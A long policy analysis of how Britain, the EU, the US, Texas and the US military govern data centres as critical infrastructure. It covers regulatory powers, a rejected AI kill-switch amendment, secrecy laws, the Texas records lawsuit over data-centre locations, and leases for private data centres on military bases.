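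An AI developer that trains models in its own building might count as an enterprise operator, but the higher threshold of 10 megawatts would rarely exempt it, since a major training run already needed at least about that much power in 2023. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), describes government "AI Growth Zones" that can support data centers of more than 500 megawatts. Britain's data centers now have a total capacity of about 2 gigawatts.

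Kanishka Narayan, the minister for artificial intelligence, told a committee of MPs that the bill uses a data center's capacity as a proxy for its importance (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). Capacity is only a rough guide, because a small site may run something that a hospital can't do without. Narayan added that smaller sites would be partly covered if they were critical suppliers to an essential service.

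The regulator would be Ofcom, which already oversees British telecoms and broadcasting. Within three months of designation, an operator would have to give Ofcom its name, address and contact details, and report significant changes afterwards. Ofcom could demand further information, carry out inspections, interview staff and enter the premises to examine equipment. If it found a breach, it could issue a formal notice, order interim security measures and impose fines, including daily fines while the breach went on. *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, puts the maximum fine at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Regulators could also recover their costs through fees on the companies they regulate.

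Operators would also have to report serious incidents. They would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, and copy both to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They would then have to tell any customers who had probably been harmed. Data centers would also have to report near misses and failures that do not affect the computer networks, such as a loss of cooling. Later regulations would set how serious an incident must be to require a report.

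These powers would solve some of the problems faced by the county inspector who could not get past the gate. Ofcom would know where each large site is and would have a legal right to enter. But its task would be to check that the site is secure and reliable. The bill would not help an official who wants to measure turbine exhaust, and the duties in the factsheet do not require an operator to tell Ofcom what AI systems it trains. The factsheet also contains no commitment to a public register, so neighbors might learn no more than they know now.

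The bill also exempts some services on national-security grounds. Ofcom would have no authority over data center services that Britain's intelligence agencies provide, or over services that handle "secret" or "top secret" data for the government. Other government data centers would be covered. As the factsheet words it, the exemption applies to a service, not a whole company, so an operator with one secret government contract would still answer to Ofcom for the rest of its business. The exemption would be difficult to apply in a building that houses both kinds of work, because Ofcom might need to inspect a cooling plant that also serves the halls used for exempt work.

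### Who could order a British data center to stop

The bill gives ministers emergency powers during major cyber incidents. *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that a minister could direct regulators and companies to take specific, proportionate steps, such as increasing monitoring or temporarily isolating a network. Isolation would cut a data center off from its users, although the computers inside could keep running.

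MPs disagreed about who would oversee the minister. In committee in February 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer returned to the question of whether Parliament could scrutinize a direction after the government had redacted it for national security, as recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). Any law of this type has this gap. A secret order may be justified during an attack, but someone outside the ministry must eventually be able to read it.

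*Alex Sobel's amendment*, proposed by the Labour MP, would have allowed regulations giving a minister explicit power to order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems running in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency." Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed something similar in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net," according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

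The British government rejected the "kill switch" proposal, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available, or was developed, elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That argument is good for a model that people can reach on foreign servers, but less convincing for a system that does its damage from a British building, such as an AI agent that is breaking into other networks, because closing the building would at least take those computers away from it. A minister with only the power to isolate networks might achieve much the same if the operator obeyed.

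### From data centers to AI developers

In October 2026 ministers began using the bill to address AI itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said the government could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess their risks. On October 19 the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The same package would limit sharing information abroad to European partners and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

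In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish them if they refuse. On her reading, a developer could come under the law as a "critical supplier" merely because a British data center or energy company used its model. She also complains that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament would have about one day to examine it, and she argues that extra rules could delay British access to the best foreign models.

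Her complaint about the procedure fits securitization theory well, since ministers cited an urgent threat and Parliament got less time than usual. The result is less typical, because the security argument supports an outside inspector, while the theory's standard examples involve a government escaping scrutiny. Whether this is good for oversight depends on how ministers would use such a wide power and whether the courts and Parliament could check them.

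### When the British rules would start

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The government introduced it on November 12, 2025, and the Commons passed it on June 16, 2026, according to the list of stages in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on December 7.

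The duties would not take effect as soon as the bill passes. Ministers must first make further regulations, and the government plans to phase in the duties and consult on the technical thresholds, according to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026). There is no fixed date for data centers. An unofficial estimate from ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a website for compliance staff, is that most of the law will take effect around 2028. If that is right, the first enforceable duty will come about four years after the designation.

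A Lords committee thinks even the finished law will be too weak. In a November report, it said the government appeared "complacent" about threats from Russia, China and Iran, according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). The committee wanted the rules to cover more organizations, and it wanted regulators to have enough staff and money to enforce them. The fees should help with money, but Ofcom will also need people who understand power and cooling systems.

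### The European Union's two directives

The European Union already has a law of this kind. The NIS2 directive of 2022, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, classes large data center companies as essential entities. National authorities may inspect them on site, scan their systems and demand evidence, even when no incident has occurred. Hogan Lovells gives the directive's cap on fines as €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, half the British percentage. A companion law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, covers sabotage, natural disasters and other physical threats. It requires governments to identify critical operators of digital infrastructure but exempts those operators from most of its duties, because NIS2 already requires them to protect their systems against physical threats.

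Both directives leave national security to the member states. Under NIS2, a government may exempt a company's work for defense, national security or law enforcement, and nobody has to hand over information if disclosing it would harm a state's essential security interests. As in Britain, the regulator still oversees the company's other work. But each government decides how far its security interests extend, so a data center that does both kinds of work could be more open to inspectors in one country than in another.

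### The American sector system

The United States divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, dams and financial services. Each has a lead federal agency that is supposed to help owners identify threats, assess risks and respond to incidents. The Department of Homeland Security leads or co-leads ten of the sectors and has delegated nine of those to its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Mark Montgomery's written testimony for the April hearing (Montgomery 2026). Montgomery is a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Data centers and cloud services fall partly under the information technology sector and partly under the communications sector. CISA leads both, but that role doesn't give it a general power to inspect a data center or fine its owner.

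CISA therefore depends on companies being willing to talk to it and on having enough staff to talk to them. Montgomery reports that 40% of posts in the agency's key mission areas are vacant and that it has cut staff in the division that works with companies by as much as 95%. The president's budget proposal for 2027 would cut another $707 million. In 2025 the department also suspended the council where agencies and companies privately discussed vulnerabilities. The council was exempt from the federal law that opens advisory committee meetings to the public, so suspending it deprived the government of a source of information without reducing public access.

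Montgomery wants a stronger CISA, but some of his evidence shows how little outsiders learn under the present system. CISA studied the weaknesses of US telecom networks four years ago and promised Congress it would publish the findings, but hasn't. The newest public plan for protecting the communications sector dates from 2015. CISA gave a newer version to Congress's audit office in September 2025, but Montgomery couldn't find a public copy online. He questions the usefulness of a plan that owners and operators can't easily find.

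### The April 2026 hearing

Representative Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the hearing, said the existing system does not make clear which federal agency should understand the risks to data centers, coordinate with companies or lead the response to an attack. Making data centers their own critical-infrastructure sector might settle that question. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that three of the four witnesses favored some form of separate treatment.

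Robert Mayer of USTelecom, an industry group, saw a benefit in a coordinating council just for data centers. Montgomery proposed a sector that combined data centers with cloud providers, because the same companies often own both. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 63% of the market. Samuel Visner, who chairs an organization that shares threat information among space companies, agreed that data centers needed protection as critical infrastructure. But his written statement (Visner, 2026) was about satellites, and he supported protecting data centers only with a few remarks about how much the economy and the military depend on them.

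The fourth witness, Scott Algeier, runs a similar organization for information technology companies. He took no position on a new sector, but said data centers "are integrated already into the critical infrastructure discussions" and pointed to a group that his organization had set up for them. This was the closest anyone at the hearing came to questioning the need for a new sector. His point is fair, because a company that already belongs to two sectors may gain little from joining a third.

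Presidential policy sets the list of critical-infrastructure sectors, so a House subcommittee cannot add one. A 2021 law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to review the list and recommend changes to the president. A 2024 revision of the policy did not give cloud computing its own sector, which disappointed some experts. No separate data center sector appears to have been created between the hearing and early December 2026.

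The people in CyberScoop's account disagreed about coordination, but CyberScoop doesn't report any of them asking for an inspector with the right to enter a data center. An American sector would therefore be much weaker than the British regime, even though Britain's designation came up at the hearing as a precedent.

### How information shared with the US government becomes secret

Companies are often reluctant to tell the government about their weaknesses, since a reporter could request the records or a competitor could use them. After the September 11 attacks, Congress tried to overcome this reluctance with the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. The process has four steps:

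1. A company decides to share information that is not normally public and that concerns the security of critical infrastructure. It could be a vulnerability assessment, a record of past breakdowns or a plan for recovering from an attack. The company must act voluntarily, which means that the agency has not used a legal power to demand the information.
2. The company attaches a statement that it expects protection under the act, and certifies that the information is not customarily public.
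3. CISA treats the material as protected from the moment it arrives. Its staff check whether it qualifies and, if so, mark it as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information.
4. Federal, state and local officials may then see the material if they have had training, work on homeland security and need the information for that work.

Once protected, the submission and the name of the company that sent it are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. If CISA passes the submission to a state or city, state and local public-records laws don't apply to it either. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be fired.

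The act also bars anyone from using a submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, as long as the company sent it in good faith. The department's rules bar agencies from using it for "collateral regulatory purposes" without consent. There are exceptions for criminal investigations and for disclosure to Congress and its audit office.

Suppose a data center operator tells CISA that its fuel tanks would leak in a flood. An environmental agency that received the submission could not base a fine on it, and a neighbor whose well was polluted after a flood could not use it in court. But the act lets both seek the same facts independently. The agency could inspect the tanks under its ordinary powers, and the neighbor's lawyer could ask a court to make the company produce its engineers' original report. A company also cannot satisfy a legal duty to report something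 by submitting it voluntarily to CISA, and information it provides to obtain a license or permit doesn't count as voluntary.

The independent route is hard to use in practice, because a lawyer can only ask for a report she suspects exists. Senator Patrick Leahy called the 2002 measure the worst weakening of the Freedom of Information Act in its history. Supporters replied that without protection the government would never receive the information, so the public would lose nothing. Montgomery's testimony gives this reply some support. After the department suspended the private council in 2025, industry leaders canceled meetings and refused to share the findings of a cybersecurity working group.

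In 2009 a California appeals court limited how local governments can use the Critical Infrastructure Information Act to withhold records. Santa Clara County had refused to give an open-government group its digital map of land parcels, partly on the grounds that it had submitted the map to Homeland Security and received protection for it. The court ruled against the county because the act's ban on disclosure applies to governments that receive protected information from the federal government, and the county had supplied the map itself. Under that ruling, a county that sends its data center permits to CISA can't use the act to withhold its own copies. A state public-records exemption may still let the county withhold them, as the one in Texas's homeland security law does.

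### Trespass, protests and drones

After the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, several U.S. states raised the penalties for trespassing at critical infrastructure. Under Oklahoma's 2017 law, an early model, willfully entering such a site without permission can bring a fine of at least $1,000 or six months in jail. If the trespasser meant to damage equipment or impede operations, the offense is a felony, with a fine of at least $10,000 or a year in prison. An organization that conspires with the trespasser can face ten times the fine.

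Oklahoma's original list named refineries, power plants, pipelines, telephone switching offices and many other facilities, but not data centers. Texas banned low drone flights over critical infrastructure in 2015, and its original list did not name data centers either. The Texas list does include structures that are part of a system for providing telecommunications, which a prosecutor might argue includes some data centers. Legislatures often amend these lists, and some may since have added data centers by name, so protesters and reporters have to check each state's current law.

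Adding data centers to such a list would affect demonstrators who block a construction gate more than burglars or a foreign military, because "impeding operations" could turn a minor offense into a felony. Ordinary criminal law already punishes burglars, so the change would have little effect on them, and it would have none on a foreign military. It could also affect reporters who are never convicted. A freelancer who follows protesters through a fence risks the same arrest as they do, and a news organization's lawyers may tell its staff to stay outside.

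Drone restrictions limit what outsiders can see from beyond the fence. A drone with an ordinary or thermal camera can show how many turbines a site has and which are running. Texas makes it an offense, with some exceptions, to fly a drone over a listed facility at 400 feet or below. Press photographers challenged the state's drone laws, and a trial judge struck them down in 2022. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2023, holding that the no-fly rules regulate flight, not speech. In 2016 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to create a way for owners of certain fixed sites, including critical infrastructure, to request drone restrictions.

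These flight restrictions have some security value because a guard who sees a drone over a closed site has a reason to act at once, but they can't physically stop an armed drone. A legislature could keep most of the security value while exempting regulators and letting journalists apply for permission to fly, with a short deadline for a decision.

### Whether the label shields operators

There is little evidence so far from Britain that designation lets companies hide behind national security, as critics fear. The 2024 designation took no existing power away from an overseer, and the bill adds a regulator that can enter premises and impose fines. The government has separately made it easier to build data centers. Local authorities must now give "substantial weight" to the national need for them, and developers can choose to have a minister, rather than the local council, decide a major project,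 according to Clark and colleagues. These changes weaken local control, but they come from planning law and would benefit companies even without the designation.

The fear that critical-infrastructure status will increase secrecy has a better basis in the United States than in Britain, though the status isn't quite the cause in either country. The 2002 act covers any system so vital that its loss would seriously weaken national security, the economy or public health. A large data center can meet that definition, so its owner can already ask for protection. Making data centers a separate sector would give the owner a sector council and a clearer contact in government, but probably little extra secrecy.

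Congress can pair critical-infrastructure status with a strong regulator. Electric utilities also belong to a critical infrastructure sector, but they must meet security standards, and auditors check that they do. These standards are enforced under the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in charge of grid reliability. Congress has passed no comparable law for the physical security of data centers.

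A 2022 US law directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a rule requiring many critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and federal and state agencies generally can't use them to take enforcement action against the company that filed them. A British operator, by contrast, would report to the same regulator that could fine it. The American protections should make companies more candid, but the British regulator can act on what it receives. A law could provide much of both benefits by protecting the report and giving the agency a separate right to inspect the site after receiving it.

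## The Texas lawsuit over data center locations

On October 5, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas asked a judge to let it withhold the county and regional water planning area of each data center in a survey it had run. The commission, which regulates the state's utilities, sued the office of state attorney general Ken Paxton, which rules on public-records disputes. *PUC sues Paxton's office over release of data center records* (Martinez and Goldenstein, 2026) reports that the commission says these details could help terrorists. The commission isn't asking to keep the whole survey secret. If it wins, it can withhold the two details from the public but will still have them itself.

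### The survey of water and power use

In 2025 Texas legislators used a budget rider to order the commission to collect figures on water and energy use at data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Representative Armando Walle, who wrote the rider, told Courier Texas that he wanted to fill gaps in the data on commercial water use. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the commission asked operators how much water they used, where they got it, how they cooled their computers, how much electricity they needed, and whether it came from the grid or from a plant on the site. The last question is especially useful for outside oversight, because a utility has no meter readings for power generated on the site.

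Companies didn't have to answer the survey. At a hearing in June 2026, commission staff told legislators that only 28 companies had replied, less than a third of those surveyed. One legislator called the response "pretty pathetic." The replies covered 92 facilities at various stages of development.

The Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply, runs a separate survey that data centers must answer by law. Its response rate was even lower, at 17% in 2025. The maximum fine for ignoring it is $500. The commission's spokesman said the commission was as frustrated as the legislators about the response to its own survey, according to Texas Standard's *Texas asked data centers to report their water use*.

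The state has trouble contacting data center operators because it has no complete list of them (Martin 2026, *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*). In October, Paxton's office sent letters to 156 data centers demanding their water reports (Waltens 2026, *Paxton Demands Water Usage Reports From 156 Texas Data Centers*). The regulator's information therefore has large gaps, but these gaps exist because companies don't reply and are unrelated to what the commission publishes.

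### The Homeland Security Act and the attorney general

A Texas agency that wants to withhold a requested record usually has to ask the attorney general's office for a ruling. The ruling settles most disputes, but the Star-Telegram found agencies that sued, at taxpayers' expense, after the office ruled against them. State law lets an agency bring such a suit only to challenge a ruling that it must release something, so Paxton's office must have decided that the two geographic facts were public.

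The commission relies on the Texas Homeland Security Act. The act's provision on critical infrastructure, section 418.181, makes a document or part of a document confidential if it identifies "technical details of particular vulnerabilities" to terrorism. In an earlier letter ruling on the same provision, the Texas Attorney General held that a record isn't confidential merely because it relates to a government body's security concerns. On a plain reading, the commission's case is weak, because a county name isn't a technical detail and doesn't by itself identify a vulnerability.

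The commission had already made much the same argument about cryptocurrency mines. A 2023 law requires mines that draw more than 75 megawatts to register with it. Reporters at several news outlets asked for the registered names, locations, owners and power consumption, and the commission refused. On May 15, 2025, the attorney general's office ruled largely for the reporters because the commission had "failed to demonstrate" that the records identified technical details of particular vulnerabilities, according to Straight Arrow News. The outlet has a stake in the case because one of its reporters had requested the records. The commission sued in June 2025, arguing that terrorists who knew the mines' locations and power use could attack the grid by manipulating the supply of reliable electricity.

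Neither suit appears to have produced a published court decision by early December 2026, more than 17 months after the first one began. An agency that sues can gain a lot from delay alone, because a site may have doubled in size by the time a court orders the release of its 2025 power figure.

In securitization theory's terms, the commission made a securitizing move in each case. The first audience whose consent it needed was the attorney general's office, which refused, and the next is the court. The 2025 suit came before the drone strikes in the Gulf, so the strikes can't be why the commission first made the argument, though they may make a judge more receptive to it.

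An older case may help the commission. In 2005 the Texas Department of Public Safety sued the attorney general's office to avoid releasing footage from security cameras in the state Capitol, as The Austin Chronicle reported in *Hiding Behind Homeland Security Act, DPS Sues AG* (2005). A magazine wanted the footage to check rumors that legislators had been pressured in a back hallway before a vote on school vouchers. Greg Abbott, who is now the governor and appoints the utility commissioners, was the attorney general whose office had approved the release. In 2010 a state appeals court sided with the department because the footage showed what the cameras could do, and another section of the act protects details of security systems. Judges may therefore read the act more broadly than the attorney general does. However, a list of counties doesn't reveal anything about a security system, as the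 footage did.

### The mosaic argument at its strongest

The commission says that a county name becomes sensitive when combined with the other answers, which cover electricity demand, water sources, cooling technology and the utilities that serve each site. This is known as the mosaic argument, and it can be sound.

If the commission publishes the survey without company names, one row might describe a data center that draws 300 megawatts, cools its computers by evaporating water, and gets all the water from one supplier. An attacker can't do much with that, because he doesn't know which building the row describes. If the row also gives the county, he can look at a public map and may find only one data center of that size there. He would then know that he could stop that building by wrecking a pumping station several miles outside its fence. The county name lets him combine two sets of facts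 that were each fairly harmless. Researchers have identified patients in supposedly anonymous medical records in the same way.

The argument also applies to the grid, where supply and demand must match at every moment. If several very large users drop off at once, the surplus can cause power plants to disconnect to prevent damage. In 2024 an official at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, estimated that cryptocurrency mines alone could draw 2,600 megawatts, about as much as the city of Austin on a warmer-than-average day. Attackers with a list of the largest users and their locations could pick the few whose loss would do the most damage. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Straight Arrow News that the commission's argument had some "credence", although he favored releasing the data.

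The commission can't know what an attacker already has, and it can't take a record back after publishing it. It could add both points to its argument, but they apply to every record the state holds, so they are no basis for choosing which ones to withhold.

### What a county name adds for an attacker

Texas has 254 counties, averaging about 1,000 square miles each, and 16 water planning areas that are far larger. Knowing only a facility's county would not let an attacker target it with a drone or truck bomb, but several other sources give more exact locations. Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford (2026), in *A data center boom is coming to Texas. See where they're going*, identified at least 248 planned projects for the Texas Tribune and put them on a public map. The commission's survey covers fewer than half as many facilities, although the two lists probably overlap only in part because the survey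 also includes existing sites. Community groups have made their own maps, and satellite images show sites where construction has started.

Local governments also routinely publish data center locations. The technology company Viridien is suing the city of Brenham and the attorney general to block the release of records about a computing center it plans to build there. The city's statement about the lawsuit gave the project's street address, according to KWHI's *Viridien Suing City of Brenham, Attorney General to Block Release of Records*.

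The location of most data centers is therefore no secret, and the commission's best argument is that the county would help an attacker match a row in the survey to a building. But withholding the county wouldn't reliably prevent this. The survey also covers the utilities that serve each site, and the commission hasn't asked the court to protect those answers. The name of a city water department identifies the area about as well as the county does, though the name of a power company with lines across half the state reveals less. Electricity demand can also be a clue, because few sites draw 300 megawatts. If the published survey includes company names, an attacker can skip the matching.

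By the commission's logic, it would next have to withhold the utilities, then the water sources, then the electricity demand, until nothing useful was left. It would make more sense to publish the county and withhold the dependence on a single water supplier, which is the dangerous part of the imaginary row. A request to withhold that dependence would also fit the Homeland Security Act much better, because a single point of failure is a technical detail of a vulnerability.

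Rhodes and Ed Hirs, an energy economist at the University of Houston, both pointed out that data on power plants is public, even though the grid depends on them. This doesn't prove that publishing the data is safe, but it's hard to see why data centers, which draw power from the grid, need more secrecy than the plants that supply it.

Two months after the commission told a court that county names could aid terrorists, ERCOT, which the commission oversees, treated them as the safe alternative to exact coordinates. Governor Abbott had ordered a review of proposed data centers in August 2026, and ERCOT planned to publish some of the data it collected, including water use, electricity demand and noise levels, according to *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* (Foxhall, 2026). Developers raised security concerns about releasing exact coordinates. On December 3 ERCOT announced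 that it would publish only the county, and only with the developer's consent, according to *Texas makes it harder to track where new data centers are being built* (Skinner, 2026).

By that date, the developers of only six of the 433 projects under review had agreed to publication. Developers have until December 15 to decide. If the number stays near six even though ERCOT has dropped the coordinates, most developers probably had reasons other than fear of attack to refuse.

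### What the public loses

Water shortages are local, so a statewide total is little help to someone whose town relies on one reservoir. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin estimate that data centers could account for 3% to 9% of the state's water use by 2040. A site that barely affects that percentage could still take a large share of a small county's supply. Texas also plans its water by region, so a resident who knew the data centers' planning area could compare their demand with the supply expected there. If she knows neither the county nor the planning area, she can't connect the water figures to any river, aquifer or town.

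Secrecy about data centers hinders someone tracking local water use more than it hinders an attacker, who needs only one building and can find it on a map or by driving past. Tracking water use requires the total for every site in the area, and satellite images don't show how many gallons a building uses.

She can't easily get the figures from her water utility either. The San Antonio Water System refused to release recent usage records for 36 data centers, according to KSAT's *Texas law shields San Antonio-area data center water usage from public records* (2026). The utility cited a law on smart-meter data whose author, Representative Diego Bernal, says he meant it to protect families from payday lenders. It was following a February 2026 ruling by the attorney general's office that the law also covers commercial customers. The same office that opposes the commission over county names has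 therefore helped to close a better source of water data, without relying on an argument about terrorism.

Some oversight remains because the commission keeps the full survey. Its staff can compare a site's water use with the local supply, and Texas legislators can obtain confidential records for their legislative work. But outsiders can't tell whether anyone in government has made that comparison, and they can't correct the data. Companies report their own figures, and a farmer whose well level has dropped may have more reason to question a figure than an official in Austin does.

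Publishing totals would help. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, suggested that agencies "aggregate and anonymize" the answers to protect companies. County totals would offer little protection, because with 92 facilities in 254 counties, a total would often cover only one site. Totals for the 16 planning areas would cover almost six facilities each on average. The commission could release those totals for areas with several sites and let residents view the county figures under supervision, as people can view chemical plants' hazard data in federal reading rooms.

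### Secrecy for business reasons

Developers of Texas data centers use nondisclosure agreements and shell companies to keep the details of their deals from the public, according to *Why it's so hard to find information about Texas data centers* (Goldenstein and Foxhall, 2026). Much of the secrecy around these data centers has nothing to do with attackers. Local officials who sign a nondisclosure agreement promise not to reveal what a developer tells them about a project, so they may know a good deal about its size and water needs that their voters don't. A shell company can buy the land or apply for permits without revealing who is behind it.

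Developers defend confidentiality as a normal part of competition. Diorio told legislators that data centers are "a fast moving and highly competitive industry" and that companies have to protect proprietary information. He was talking about the state's surveys, but the same argument applies to land deals. If a large technology company's interest in a site becomes known, the landowner will raise the price and a rival may seek the same power connection. City officials may also want confidentiality because they fear losing the project to another town.

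These are fair reasons to keep quiet while a company is still choosing a site, but they are much weaker once it has the land and needs a public decision on zoning or water. In Cibolo, near San Antonio, a council member said she learned from a news article in July 2026 that a data center had won approval in her city. KSAT doesn't report whether a nondisclosure agreement was the cause, but if a council member can miss the decision, residents have little chance of objecting in time.

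Texas law limits business secrecy more than security secrecy. A city can't sign away its duties under the public-records law, so a nondisclosure agreement protects a record only if one of the law's exemptions also covers it. The exemption for tax breaks and other incentives a city offers a company ends when they reach a deal. A company can also waive its own secrecy at any time. But records that are confidential under the Homeland Security Act stay closed indefinitely, even if the company doesn't object to their release.

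An official who wants to withhold a record therefore has good reason to cite security, even if the real concern is commercial. Bill Aleshire, an Austin lawyer who has worked on public-records cases for more than 25 years, told Straight Arrow News that agencies "misuse the terrorist excuse," though he accepts that it is sometimes legitimate. There is no evidence that the commission is acting for the companies. It says it wants better data from them, and promising secrecy might get it more replies. Federal law offers the same bargain to companies that volunteer information about infrastructure. But the state's experience suggests that secrecy doesn't determine whether companies reply. A $500 fine gives them very little reason to answer even a mandatory survey.

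State officials in Texas have responded to the secrecy mainly by demanding information for themselves. Abbott's review asked developers who owned each project, what public incentives it would receive and how it planned to generate power. He also stopped projects from advancing toward a grid connection until the state had verified them, which gives developers a far stronger reason to answer than a small fine does. The state can therefore learn who owns the shell companies, but the information can be published only if the developer consents. A Florida Senate bill for the 2026 session proposed to bar public agencies from signing confidentiality agreements with data center developers.

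Louisiana's utility regulators have been less demanding than the Texas commission. In August 2026 they voted 3-1 to reject a judge's recommendation to make information about jobs and power demand at Meta's data centers available through subpoenas (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). The Texas commission wants to withhold county names from the public, but it asked companies for the figures and is willing to publish most of the answers.

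## Private data centers on US military bases

Between October 2025 and November 2026, the US Air Force and Army offered private companies land for data centers at 19 military bases. The companies would pay for, own and run the buildings. Many towns and counties can block a data center, but they may not have that power on federal land. A data center on a base may therefore face less outside oversight, even if it has the same fences and guards as an ordinary site.

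### From one base to nineteen

The Air Force started with Davis-Monthan, a base in Tucson, Arizona. In March 2025, it asked companies in *Commercial Data Center RFI* whether they would lease up to 620 acres there, including an abandoned landfill, for a commercial data center of 500 megawatts or more. In return, the Air Force wanted equipment that would let the base run without the public grid for at least seven days.

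The request cited Executive Order 14179, which President Trump had signed in January 2025 to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. That July he signed Executive Order 14318, which directed the Defense, Interior and Energy departments to find federal sites, streamline environmental reviews and lease land competitively to projects of 100 megawatts or more, according to CoStar. The July order revoked one by President Biden that had also told the Defense and Energy departments to lease land for AI data centers, though with renewable energy, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*.

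In October 2025 the Air Force offered 3,101 acres at five bases for private AI data centers. Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025) lists 2,115 acres at Edwards in California, 300 at Davis-Monthan, 274 at Arnold in Tennessee, 219 at Robins in Georgia and 193 at Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. A project had to cost at least $500 million. It did not need any direct connection to national defense, but bidders had to have completed at least three large AI data centers in the previous three years, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force offers federal land for private-sector AI data centers* (2025). Miller announced in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* that no company would bid for the land at Arnold.

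In April 2026 the Air Force offered 12 Alaska parcels totaling 4,700 acres at Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base and Clear Space Force Station, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*.

The Army made its first offer of land for private data centers in January 2026, at Fort Hood and Fort Bliss in Texas, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and Fort Bragg in North Carolina. In March it chose Carlyle, an investment firm, for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. This gave each company an exclusive right to negotiate, but not yet a lease. The Army projects that the Fort Bliss site will begin operating in fiscal year 2027 and the Dugway site in 2029 (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private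 industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026).

On November 19, 2026, the Army offered land for data centers at nine bases. Fort Hood and Fort Bragg were on the list again. The Army added Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington, Fort Rucker in Alabama, Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, and three depots: Sierra in California, Tooele in Utah and Blue Grass in Kentucky. Between the earlier offer and this one, the Army had sought companies to build power plants, without data centers, at seven other bases.

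| Offer | Bases | Lease | Power terms | Bids due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | 5 | Up to 50 years | If the site has its own plant, the base gets first refusal on its power in a grid outage | November 14, 2025 |
| Army, January 2026 | 4 | 50 years | At least 100 megawatts behind the meter | February 23, 2026 |
| Air Force, April 2026 (Alaska) | 3 | Long-term | Bids may not assume that the government will buy power | June 29, 2026, extended from May 29 |
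| Army, June 2026 (power plants only) | 7 | Typically 50 years | Power for the base for at least 14 days in an outage | June 29, 2026 |
| Army, November 2026 | 9 | 25 years, with possible extension | Power for the base within one hour of an outage, for at least 14 days | January 18, 2027 |

In 2025, the Air Force let bidders decide whether to build a power plant. By November 2026, the Army required one and would accept a bid that didn't include a data center, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026).

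### The security case for building on a base

When the Army announced its choice of Carlyle and CyrusOne, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called AI "a strategic asset for the Army" and said the data centers would support it. The U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), the solicitation the companies had answered, gives a different objective, "to maximize the financial return" from leasing the land. The Air Force's data centers "will primarily support commercial use," according to the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, and the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees that it will use them.

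The Army may get more than rent, since Task & Purpose reports that developers at Fort Bliss and Dugway would receive the land in exchange for access to computing power. That access would be useful to the military, but it doesn't explain why the data centers have to be on bases, because the Army could also rent computing power from a data center elsewhere.

A base's gates, patrols and controlled airspace could protect a data center. But the Air Force says it will make every effort to "establish a new perimeter (move the fence)" where feasible, so that people can reach the data center without going through base security. The data center would then be on military land but outside the guarded part of the base. According to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships, the Army in its first round left the fence, police and fire protection to the developer. A company that has to supply all of this itself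 gets little more protection from burglars or saboteurs than it would on private land.

Moving the fence does more to protect the base. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that letting many people onto a base creates "a lot of room for potential espionage, let alone sabotage." She also worried about private companies being close to training exercises and test facilities. A separate entrance would keep construction crews and technicians away from most of the base, though at Edwards, where the Air Force tests aircraft, they could still watch flights from the neighboring site. Where the Air Force can't move the fence, data center staff will have to meet the base's security requirements.

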